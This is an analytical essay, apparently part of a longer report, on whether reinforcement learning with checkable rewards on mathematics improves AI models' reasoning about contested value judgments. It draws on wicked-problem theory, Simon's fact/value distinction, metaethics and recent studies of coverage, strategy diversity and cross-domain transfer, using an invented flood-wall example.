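Rittel and Webber add that every wicked problem is essentially unique, meaning that however many similarities a planner finds with an earlier problem, one further difference may outweigh them all. A city planning a subway may resemble San Francisco and still have commuters whose habits would make San Francisco's solution fail. Another town may have kept the peace by paying its downstream neighbours, but perhaps they were farmers who could spare a flooded field, so paying might not work elsewhere.

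If every situation is one of a kind, they write, bringing the habits of physical science and engineering into social policy might be "positively harmful", because people would apply solutions to cases that only look familiar. AI researchers would call this negative transfer. The argument is a better reason for caution than for expecting harm. A decisive difference between two cases may always be possible but unlikely, and doctors learn from past patients even though no two are alike. Mathematics also encourages the habit of looking for the one case that breaks a rule.

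Wicked problems also make it easier for a clever arguer to explain away contrary evidence. Suppose a city blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers, but offences keep rising. Defenders of the plan can say that crime would have risen faster without the new officers, or that it is too early to tell. Nobody can run an experiment to rule out these replies, so people tend to pick the explanation that suits their intentions. A model that argues better could expose such excuses or invent them, and training it on mathematics problems with checkable answers does not reward one use over the other.

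### What RLVR would need from the council

In *Position*, a paper calling for AI design that takes account of whole ecosystems, the computer scientist Pérez-Ortiz (2026) compares the ten properties with the usual assumptions of machine learning and notes where they conflict. For example, developers normally specify a task in advance and let a system learn by trial and error. The table makes a similar comparison for RLVR and the flood wall.

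| What RLVR needs | What the flood wall offers | Kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed prompt | Any description of the problem already leans towards some remedy | Partly one of principle: anyone can write a prompt, but the choice of wording involves a judgment |
| A score for each attempt | The people entitled to judge disagree, and the consequences have no end date | One of principle where they disagree about values, practical where they are waiting for facts |
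| Many attempts at the same problem | One wall, which nobody can remove without doing further harm | Practical: a model can write thousands of plans before anyone builds |
| An end to each attempt | The council can always study the problem further | Practical: a length limit ends the attempt |
| Practice that prepares for new cases | One unnoticed difference may outweigh every similarity | Practical, and a matter of degree |

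The practical mismatches are less serious than they look, because Rittel and Webber were writing about plans that someone carries out. A model in training only writes plans, which engineers can test in simulation. It would learn whatever the simulation includes, but if the simulation left out the villagers' trust in the town, the model would not learn to consider that trust.

Scoring the plans is harder. Developers can have another model grade each plan against a rubric (a written list of criteria), but the town and the village disagree about what the criteria should be.

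In this example with invented figures, the wall gets the highest or lowest score depending on which damage counts. Suppose a model proposes three plans: building the wall, doing nothing, or paying farmers upstream to store the water. Engineers expect flood damage of 2 million in the town and 6 million in the village with the wall, 12 million in the town and 2 million in the village if the council does nothing, and 7 million in the town and 2 million in the village if it pays the farmers. DeepSeek's version of RLVR would score each plan relative to the group. If less total damage earns a higher reward, the wall scores +0.89, the farmland plan +0.51 and doing nothing −1.40. If only damage in the village counts, the wall scores −1.41 and the other two +0.71 each.

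Training would therefore make the wall more likely under one measure and less likely under the other, even though the plans and forecasts are the same. The farmland plan gains under both, which is a good reason to look for such plans, though one may not exist. Rittel and Webber make the same point about the optimisation models of their day. They call deciding which solutions to consider and how to measure performance "the wicked part of the problem", and say it probably matters more than the subsequent search for the best solution, for which RLVR is a powerful method.

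None of this rules out transfer. A model that learns from problems about prime numbers doesn't need anyone to score its answers about the wall. Whether its training helps with the wall depends on how much reasoning can improve a value judgment.

### Simon's two kinds of premise

Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior*, his 1947 book on how organisations make decisions, that every decision rests on factual premises and value premises. He wrote it long before he argued that ill-structured problems need no special kind of thinking. *Herbert A. Simon*, a lecture note on the book (Simonsen, 1994), quotes him defining values as "ought's, however certain" and facts as "is'es, however conjectural". A wild guess about next winter's rainfall is therefore a factual premise, while the conviction that a town shouldn't drown its neighbours is a value premise, even if nobody doubts it.

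Simon's example is a park foreman who must choose among jobs such as cutting grass, planting and repairing roads. The foreman's factual premises are the budget, the methods of work and what each job costs. The value premises are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation that the law and the public expect. A foreman who learns more about costs can meet those standards more cheaply, but the costs don't determine how tidy a park should be.

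Diamantopoulos (2007), in *Thoughts on Logical Positivism, Simon's Decision Theory and the Aristotelian Teleology*, traces the division between factual and ethical claims to the logical positivists, a group of philosophers active between the two world wars. They held that a statement about the world has meaning only if someone can say what would verify it. Herbert Simon accordingly wrote that people test a factual claim by comparing it with experience, or by deducing something from it that they can check that way. He thought neither observation nor logic could show that an ethical claim is correct, because ethical terms do not reduce to factual ones. He still held much the same view in 1983. Smus, in *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, quotes him as calling reason "wholly instrumental", a help in finding the means to an end but little help in choosing the end.

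If Simon is right, training on checkable tasks should improve a model's choice of means and leave its value premises unchanged. That would still be very useful. Two councils with opposite views on the village could ask the same model for advice and each get a cheaper and better-informed plan, though they would be no closer to agreeing. People might also mistake some of the factual improvement for moral improvement, since a model whose plan accounts for the farmland upstream seems to care more about the village than one whose plan doesn't.

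The division is less clean in practice because, as Simon observed, most ends are themselves means to something further. The council may want to protect the town centre because people earn their living there. If it learns that the shops are leaving anyway, it has a factual reason to drop that goal. Only final ends can't be challenged in this way, and people seldom state them.

Diamantopoulos objects that choosing a means also involves values. Forcing a farmer to sell a field is a means of storing water, but people may oppose it whatever it achieves. Simon conceded that sorting a decision into means and ends doesn't fully separate facts from values. He preferred to list the options, work out everything that would follow from each, and then compare the results. The forced sale would then count as one of the consequences. This keeps factual and value premises apart, but the council still has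 to make a value judgment about every option it compares, and another about which consequences to include.

Other critics reject the sharp separation altogether. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues against it and cites the economist Amartya Sen's long defence of reasoned argument about ethical questions in economics. Everyday language gives these critics some support. Someone who calls the wall reckless is both describing the risk and condemning it, and it is hard to say where the description ends. But people can often separate description from judgment when they need to. The council can agree on a figure for the risk and still argue about whether it is too high.

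### How reasoning changes values

A better objection to Simon is that people do change their values by thinking about them. Suppose a councillor believes that a town may build whatever it likes on its own land. A colleague asks what she would say if the next town upstream built a wall that sent its water into their town. If she would object, she must give up her principle, accept the wall, or find a relevant difference between the two cases. She can no longer hold her value premise as comfortably as before, even though she has learned nothing new about rivers.

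Suppose someone holds five convictions that can't all be true, although any four of them can. To be consistent, she has to drop at least one. Dropping any one of the five would remove the contradiction, and she has no logical reason to prefer one choice to another.

The philosopher John Rawls developed this kind of thinking into a method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other in the light of argument and theory, and calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method begins with considered judgments, which are those a person makes in good conditions and without obvious error. For example, the council might be sure that hospital patients should leave first in a flood, and that nobody should flood a village without warning its residents.

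The council then looks for a principle that would explain both judgments, such as "protect those least able to protect themselves". But this principle also implies that the town should pay for the poorer village's defences before its own, which hardly any member believes. The members can narrow the principle, or they can decide that they were wrong about whose defences come first. Rawls allowed both and thought any judgment could be revised. He thought people might even want to change a judgment that fitted their principles perfectly, once they saw what the principles were. In the "wide" version of the method, the council would also consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them.

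In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight starts from the premise, which Simon would have accepted, that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. Knight concludes that any justification must appeal to human judgment at some point. Rawls and Simon could therefore agree that the facts about the river don't settle what the town owes the village. But Simon has the reasoner take the value premise as given, while Rawls has the reasoner treat it as open to revision.

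Training on mathematics could plausibly help with part of Rawls's method. Working out what a principle implies and finding a case it gets wrong is much like looking for a counterexample to a conjecture. Mathematics gives less practice at deciding what to give up when a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case. The premises of a contest problem are fixed, so a contestant who reaches a contradiction looks for a mistake in the working or rejects an assumption made along the way, whereas the councillor may give up any of her premises.

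Rawls didn't assume that everyone who followed the method would reach the same view, or that anyone would ever finish. A shopkeeper and a villager could each reach a coherent position and still disagree about the wall. A model starts from the judgments it absorbed in training, and better reasoning might make them more consistent without making them fairer to the village.

### What would make a value judgment better?

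Whether a more consistent value judgment is also a better one depends on what value judgments are. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies this question, and three of its main positions lead to different expectations about whether skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over.

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, it is either permissible for the town to flood the village or it isn't, and better value judgments are true more often. Realists who think people discover moral truths much as they discover mathematical ones, by reasoning from premises that seem evident, can expect considerable transfer. But other realists think discovering moral truths takes something closer to perception, like noticing that a person is frightened, and practice with prime numbers is unlikely to help with that. On either view, the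 question about the wall would have a definite answer that no one knows how to check.

For a constructivist, a moral principle is correct if it would result from the right procedure. Rawls proposed asking what people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would hold. In the case of the wall, they would choose a rule without knowing whether they will live in the town or the village. A better judgment follows the procedure more faithfully, and much of the procedure is reasoning, such as working out what each rule would mean for the people it treats worst. A constructivist who accepts this procedure therefore has good reason to expect reasoning skills to carry over. But if the right procedure requires the actual consent of the people affected, a model can't complete it by reasoning, because the villagers have to agree for themselves.

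Expressivists don't think value judgments describe anything. Franco, writing about metaethics and science, describes the wider family of views to which expressivism belongs, including those of C. L. Stevenson and R. M. Hare. On these views, people who make value judgments are expressing emotions, praising or condemning, or telling others what to do. Calling the wall unjust is a way of opposing it, and an attitude can't be accurate or inaccurate the way a forecast can. But expressivists can criticise an attitude that depends on a false forecast or clashes with the person's other attitudes. They should expect training to reduce both faults, though people or models that start with different values may still disagree afterwards.

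If different models agreed more about moral questions as their reasoning improved, that wouldn't prove realism. Models learn from much the same text, and companies often train them to satisfy similar graders, so they could agree for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Continued disagreement wouldn't refute realism either, since mathematicians can also disagree about a conjecture until someone proves it. Researchers can make more progress on the faults that realists, constructivists and expressivists all recognise, such as advice that gets the water level wrong or contradicts itself.

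### Is wickedness a matter of degree?

Rittel and Webber presented wicked problems as a distinct class, but policy researchers have since questioned whether many problems belong to it. Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* and found that the experts saw few, if any, policy problems as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. Peters and Tarpey concluded that single attributes still help in understanding a problem, but that the full list is a poor way to sort problems into types. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, also warns against calling every difficult problem wicked and suggests that wickedness may have degrees and types.

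Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe go further in *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), rejecting the concept and arguing that policy researchers already had better concepts before 1973. They replace wickedness with a scale of "problematicity", which depends mainly on the political distance between the people involved, including differences in their ideas and interests. On this scale, a problem is highly problematic only while these people are too far apart to reach even partial answers. Officials deal with it by opening some smaller questions and closing others until they can act. The council might leave the principle of the wall unresolved and first agree with the village on who will pay for flood warnings.

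In a workshop paper, *The politicality of problem structuring*, the same two researchers, Hoppe and Turnbull, separate the sources of difficulty more exactly. They ask how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on norms and values, which gives four types of problem. Pérez-Ortiz uses a similar scheme and gives examples of each type. Turning the turbines of a wind farm to produce the most energy involves well-understood physics and an agreed goal. With coral reef restoration, people share the goal but don't know how the ecosystem will respond. Cameras that detect poachers can work as intended and still cause conflict, because they also record the people who live nearby. AI-driven farming can raise both kinds of difficulty, since nobody knows its effects over decades, and large farms and smallholders want different things from it.

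If the engineers' forecasts are good, the flood wall is the same kind of problem as the cameras. It is then less wicked than Rittel and Webber's full list would suggest, but people's values still conflict, and that is the difficulty that matters most for value judgments. Better reasoning and forecasts mainly reduce uncertainty about the facts. They reduce disagreement about values only where it came from a factual mistake or an inconsistency. *Position* suggests judging plans for such problems against several objectives instead of one score, which would show the conflict but not resolve it.

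Hoppe and Turnbull also argue that a problem can move among the four types. It can look unstructured one year and structured the next, depending on events and on who has power. They describe a pull "almost like 'gravity'" towards treating problems as structured, which people in power can exploit by imposing their own definition. Rittel and Webber had likewise called it morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as tame, or to tame it too early. AI developers have a similar incentive to treat problems as structured, because they can train models far more easily on a problem that comes with a score.

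*Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* treats wicked and tame as different types of difficulty rather than matters of degree, but drops Rittel and Webber's idea that social problems are wicked and scientific problems are tame. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* criticises the concept for resting on an outdated pessimism about social science, though it agrees that templates and simple rules won't easily solve complex problems. The criticism has some force against the claim that planners can't learn by trial and error, because a council can put up a temporary barrier for one winter or change a compensation scheme that isn't working.

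Better social science would do less to resolve conflicts of values. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examines disputes over climate change, genetically modified food and fracking, in which scientific knowledge is central. It concludes that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies however much scientific information is available, so more information is unlikely to be enough to resolve it.

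Rittel and Webber considered leaving such decisions to wise and knowledgeable experts. They thought this might make the reasons and repercussions clearer but would not necessarily lead to better outcomes, because an expert also has a private idea of what is good and tries to promote it over other people's. A council that takes advice from a model would have a similar reason to ask which values the advice depends on, however good the model is at mathematics.

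## What does training on checkable answers change in a model?

When a model gets better at mathematics through RLVR, it may have learned new ways of reasoning, or it may be using reliably the ones it previously used only occasionally. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, and the answer affects what to expect for value judgments. New ways of reasoning might also help with the flood wall. But if training mostly changes how often the model uses its existing ones, the council's advice will depend on which of them training on mathematics happens to reward, and the ones the council most needs could become rarer.

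### One attempt or hundreds

To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k for a large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all, which researchers call its coverage. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

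1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Training can raise a model's accuracy while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%. Its average accuracy is 16%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, accuracy rises to 45% while coverage falls by half.

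In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a large base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

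A model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems each model had solved. They found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

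Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often but does not take it beyond what the base model could do. The base model could also solve nearly every contest problem that the trained model solved. In a check of only two problems, the base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, so it could easily have written them itself. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces, did expand the range of problems the model could solve.

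*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 even before RLVR. Much of the gain from short training came from formatting the answer correctly. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

Whether a model has gained a new ability also depends on the definition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves "capability expansion" for cases where the trained model solves a problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, this definition is almost never met, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. The dispute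 is therefore about what a model can do in a practical number of attempts. A council asking for advice, for example, will almost certainly never see a line of thought that turns up once in a million answers.

### Does longer training widen coverage?

A model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They took about 20 problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked reasoning for them, and then ran RLVR. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ideas came from the teacher, so the result agrees with what Yue's group found about distillation.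 It also shows that RLVR can build on a few ideas from a teacher.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can also become able to solve new problems without a teacher. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in ordinary training. But a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so total coverage fell.

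Their explanation is that most of the training is spent on the wrong problems. A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of eight is already almost certain to yield in 256, so more practice on it can't improve coverage. The practice still strengthens whichever solution the model favours and weakens the alternatives. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (They gave wrong answers a negative score instead of comparing them with the group, so the model could learn to avoid its failed attempts.)

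In one set of experiments, continuing ordinary training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the same training problems reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 75.2% to 70.6%. Its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

Other researchers have found that longer training widens coverage. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, explain how both findings could be true. In their analysis, the effect of training on a possible next step depends on how probable that step already is. Early training strengthens the successful steps that a model takes often and hardly affects a better one that it rarely tries. Once a common step is nearly certain, its probability can barely rise further, and whenever the model happens to try the better step, that step can gain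 probability at the common one's expense. Coverage would then shrink at first and widen later.

Yao and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training produced this kind of widening. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that those runs penalised drift from an earlier version of the model and reset periodically, and that the gains were largest where the base model had struggled. Chen's group used no such penalty and trained repeatedly on about 7,500 problems, so "longer training" meant something different in each case. Yao's mathematical analysis mainly treats an answer as a single choice, so it explains how widening could happen late in training but doesn't predict when it will.

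### The same mathematics in two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that coverage grew on some tasks and shrank on others. They also measured how training on mathematics affected performance in other areas. They trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. The table gives some of the scores before and after training, in percent.

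| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (reasoning about plans) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling other software correctly) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
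| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

After identical training, Qwen improved at science questions, planning and common sense about time, while Gemma got worse at all three. With ToolUse, Gemma improved and Qwen got worse. A result from one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

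Some of these changes are not changes in reasoning. On one ToolUse question about axolotls, Qwen made the right call to the software both before and after training, but after training it also made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, which made its answer wrong. Qwen also started as a base model, while Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions. Qwen's jump from 11.8% to 53.6% on CoQA may come largely from learning to answer in the expected form, and some of the other differences between the two models could have the same cause.

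Other losses look more like poorer judgment. In one HaluEval example, Qwen had to judge whether *First for Women* was the right answer to which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. The prompt included the dates of *Arthur's Magazine*, 1844 to 1846. Qwen correctly rejected the answer before the training but accepted it afterwards.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. It scored higher than the mathematics-only version on competitive programming (30.2% against 23.6%) and planning (72.1% against 66.1%), but slightly lower on ToolUse. Training the models to imitate 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen's on ten. This was much more damage than RLVR did, though RLVR also lowered some of each model's scores.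 None of the tests required a judgment like the council's, but other experiments have tested transfer beyond mathematics and code more widely.

The researchers measured coverage by giving the models 1,024 attempts at each problem. After the mathematics training, Qwen's accuracy on the 2024 AIME more than doubled, but its coverage fell from 90% to 83%. On the 2025 contest, coverage rose from 77% to 83% for Qwen and fell from 67% to 60% for Gemma. But each contest has only 30 questions, so each of these changes amounts to two questions. Before training, Qwen had solved one of the two questions it lost in 2024 three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once, so losing them could easily be chance.

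Results on single problems give firmer evidence. One programming task asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base version of Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first. After training on mathematics and programming, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. A planning puzzle requires moving three coloured boxes to their targets, with one stopping at a particular square on the way. After training, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. Luck can't plausibly explain either change. Training can stop a model from finding solutions it used to find often, and can also make it usually solve a problem it had never solved before.

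### Fewer strategies, and a few unfamiliar ones

To find out what caused such changes, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies Qwen used before and after the mathematics training. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Another language model then grouped the answers to each question by their main idea, ignoring wording, notation and arithmetic mistakes. For example, using algebra and checking every case counted as two different strategies, while doing the same algebra in different symbols counted as one.

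The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming question, eight of the base model's 16 answers used an efficient search through a sorted list, six compared the numbers pair by pair, and two used a third method. After training, all 16 used the efficient search. This narrowing was mostly an improvement, because comparing every pair is slow. The same kind of change would explain how a good method disappeared in the task with 100,000 numbers.

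The trained model also used strategies that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. It did so in 487 of its 3,840 answers (12.7%). These strategies aren't necessarily new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 answers. It would help to measure how often a second batch of 16 base answers contains a strategy missing from the first.

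The analysis covers only Qwen and only questions with checkable answers, but it shows that the variety of ideas can shrink, not just the variety of wording.

### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain how practice on some problems changes the choice of strategy on others. It splits an answer into two stages. Given a problem x, the language model first chooses a strategy z and then uses it to produce an answer y, so that

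P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

For the flood wall, the strategy might be to calculate which plan causes the least damage. The second stage would be doing that calculation and writing up the result.

Practice on one problem affects another to the extent that the language model represents the two in similar ways. If φ(x) is the list of numbers that represents problem x, the overlap between a new problem x′ and a training problem xᵢ is

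c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′) · φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖².

Theorem 4.1 of the paper describes how the choice of strategy on the new problem changes. If P₀ is a probability before training and Pₜ the same probability after training for a time t, then

Pₜ(z | x′) ∝ P₀(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [Pₜ(z | xᵢ) / P₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ).

When training makes a strategy more common on some problems, the strategy also becomes more common on a new problem that overlaps with them. More overlap makes the effect stronger.

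The theorem also says where the process ends. For each strategy, add up the overlaps of all the training problems that the strategy can solve. Let S be the strategy with the highest total, or the set of strategies that tie for it. Training eliminates everything outside S and keeps the original proportions within it. If V is the set of valid strategies for the new problem, the final chance of choosing a valid one is

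P(V | x′) = P₀(S ∩ V | x′) / P₀(S | x′).

Suppose that before training, a model asked about the flood wall has a 0.5 chance of calculating which option does the least total damage, a 0.3 chance of weighing the claims of the town and the village, and a 0.2 chance of questioning the framing (for example, by asking whether the choice has to be about a wall). Suppose also that only the last two strategies are valid, because a calculation of total damage ignores who suffers it. The model then starts with a 0.5 chance of using a valid strategy.

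| What training favours | Calculating | Weighing claims | Questioning the framing | Chance of a valid strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Calculating alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculating and weighing equally | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Weighing alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model never sees the flood wall problem in training, yet by the end its chance of approaching the problem properly can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In all three cases the model stops questioning the framing, even when its chance of using a valid strategy reaches 1. Contest problems come already framed, so a contestant seldom gains anything by rejecting the question. But someone probably has to question the framing to think of storing the water on farmland upstream.

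Real training stops before these end points. Suppose the model starts with the same probabilities on a single training problem, and training raises the probability of calculation from 0.5 to 0.9 and cuts each of the other two to a fifth of its starting value. With an overlap of 0.5, the probabilities for the flood wall become 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, so the chance of a valid strategy falls to 0.25 rather than to zero. If the flood wall has no overlap with any training problem, its probabilities don't change.

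The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the language model chooses from a fixed list of strategies and that its representations of problems stay the same during training, although RLVR normally changes them. It also assumes that the training problems don't overlap (a weaker condition would do) and that the model can learn the right answers to all of them. The end points also require training to continue until it settles, with an extremely small but nonzero penalty for drifting from the original model. The theorem is more useful for explaining why identical training can help one model and hurt another than for predicting a particular score.

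It also covers only which strategy the model chooses, not how well the model carries it out. After RLVR, a model might weigh the two sides' claims less often but more carefully, noticing a contradiction it would once have missed. The falling probabilities could therefore understate how well the model would serve the council.

The theorem takes the set of valid strategies as given, which is a deeper difficulty for value judgments. In mathematics, a strategy is valid if it can lead to the right answer, but people disagree about which strategies are valid for the flood wall. A councillor who believes that the town should minimise total damage would say that calculating is the only valid approach. On that view, training that favoured calculation alone would raise the chance of a valid strategy from 0.5 to 1 instead of lowering it to 0. The mathematics can describe how a model's habits shift,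 but calling the shift a gain or a loss requires a value judgment.

### Would an earlier version be better at philosophy?

The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* suggests that a model may do open-ended work such as philosophy and strategy better before heavy training on checkable problems (RLVR) than after it. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so they could use an earlier copy for this work. The main reasons are that RLVR may leave a model with fewer distinct ideas and make it less willing to admit uncertainty.

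The evidence that RLVR leaves models with fewer ideas comes mostly from mathematics and programming. The essay points out that common measures of variety count words and phrasings, so a model could score low while having as many ideas as before. Cheng counted strategies instead, which partly answers this objection, at least for checkable questions. Chen's results most directly support using an intermediate checkpoint, because stopping after five passes kept nearly all of the accuracy and more of the coverage. The essay also notes that RLVR isn't the only cause of lost variety, since training on human preferences narrows a model's output too. Even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning, it adds, may have learned from the reasoning traces of earlier RLVR models.

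Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) discourages models from admitting uncertainty because it usually rewards only right answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always does at least as well. If wrong answers lost 1 point, guessing would be worthwhile only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

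Tu and colleagues counted how many factual questions models left unanswered. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, left 81. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen left 2,492, while a counterpart trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning left 63. Another counterpart, trained to imitate reasoning traces, left 76, so the drop isn't unique to RLVR.

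A model that answers more often isn't always more overconfident. On questions that both DeepSeek models attempted, R1 was right more often (34.6% against 27.5%), and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was smaller. In a smaller version of Qwen, that gap grew after reasoning training and accuracy fell slightly. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people and its predecessor, o1, to 16%, but the two models differ in more than how much RLVR they received.

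These questions all have answers, but the greater danger for the council is a model that treats a disputed matter as settled. For example, a good reply to the essay's question "Which moral theory is correct?" would explain why philosophers still disagree. The essay's author knows of no measurement of whether models get worse at this as RLVR continues, so the evidence on uncertainty supports the hypothesis only by analogy.

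One reply is that RLVR suppresses variety without deleting it. A user can ask for several answers at once, or raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The essay accepts that these methods recover real variety, but they may not recover all of it. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. In Cheng's programming task, a method that had worked in more than a third of attempts produced no successes in 1,024. The model may still contain that method, but a user could not practically recover it by repeating the question. The council may have an easier case, because it can ask for reasons to reject the choice between building the wall and doing nothing.

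Lost coverage may also matter less for philosophy than for mathematics. When a base model solves a maths problem once in 256 attempts, a program can pick out the successful one, but it can't pick out the best of 256 essays on what the town owes the village. A council would read only one essay, or perhaps five, so the quality of a typical essay matters more to it than the best of hundreds. People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have thought of, though, so the council would probably notice if one essay in five suggested the farmland upstream.

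Philosophical work also needs skills that RLVR seems to strengthen, such as following a long argument and checking its steps. The essay suggests researchers might use one model to generate ideas and another to criticize them. It also proposes a direct test of the hypothesis. Some developers publish base, instruction-following and reasoning versions of the same model. Trained philosophers could grade each version's answers on whether it noticed a false premise, considered alternatives and kept track of its own uncertainty.

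## How far do the gains reach beyond mathematics and code?

Cheng and colleagues found that training on the same mathematics problems pushed Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions on several other subjects, so one experiment is not enough to establish how far the gains from checkable tasks reach. Three other studies, from 2025 and 2026, trained models in one area and tested them in many. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that gains from mathematics spread widely, another that they fade outside mathematics and programming, and a third that some of them reach ordinary conversation. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the models and tests used.

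### Rewards or worked solutions

A developer can teach a model mathematics by rewarding right answers, as in RLVR, or by having it imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. Both versions started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The imitation version learned only from those of a larger Qwen model's reasoning traces that ended in the right answer. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

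| Test | Before | After RLVR | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (reasoning about plans) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
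| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two versions ended up almost equally good at mathematics. Outside mathematics, RLVR raised all eight scores the researchers measured, though some only slightly, while imitation sharply lowered several.

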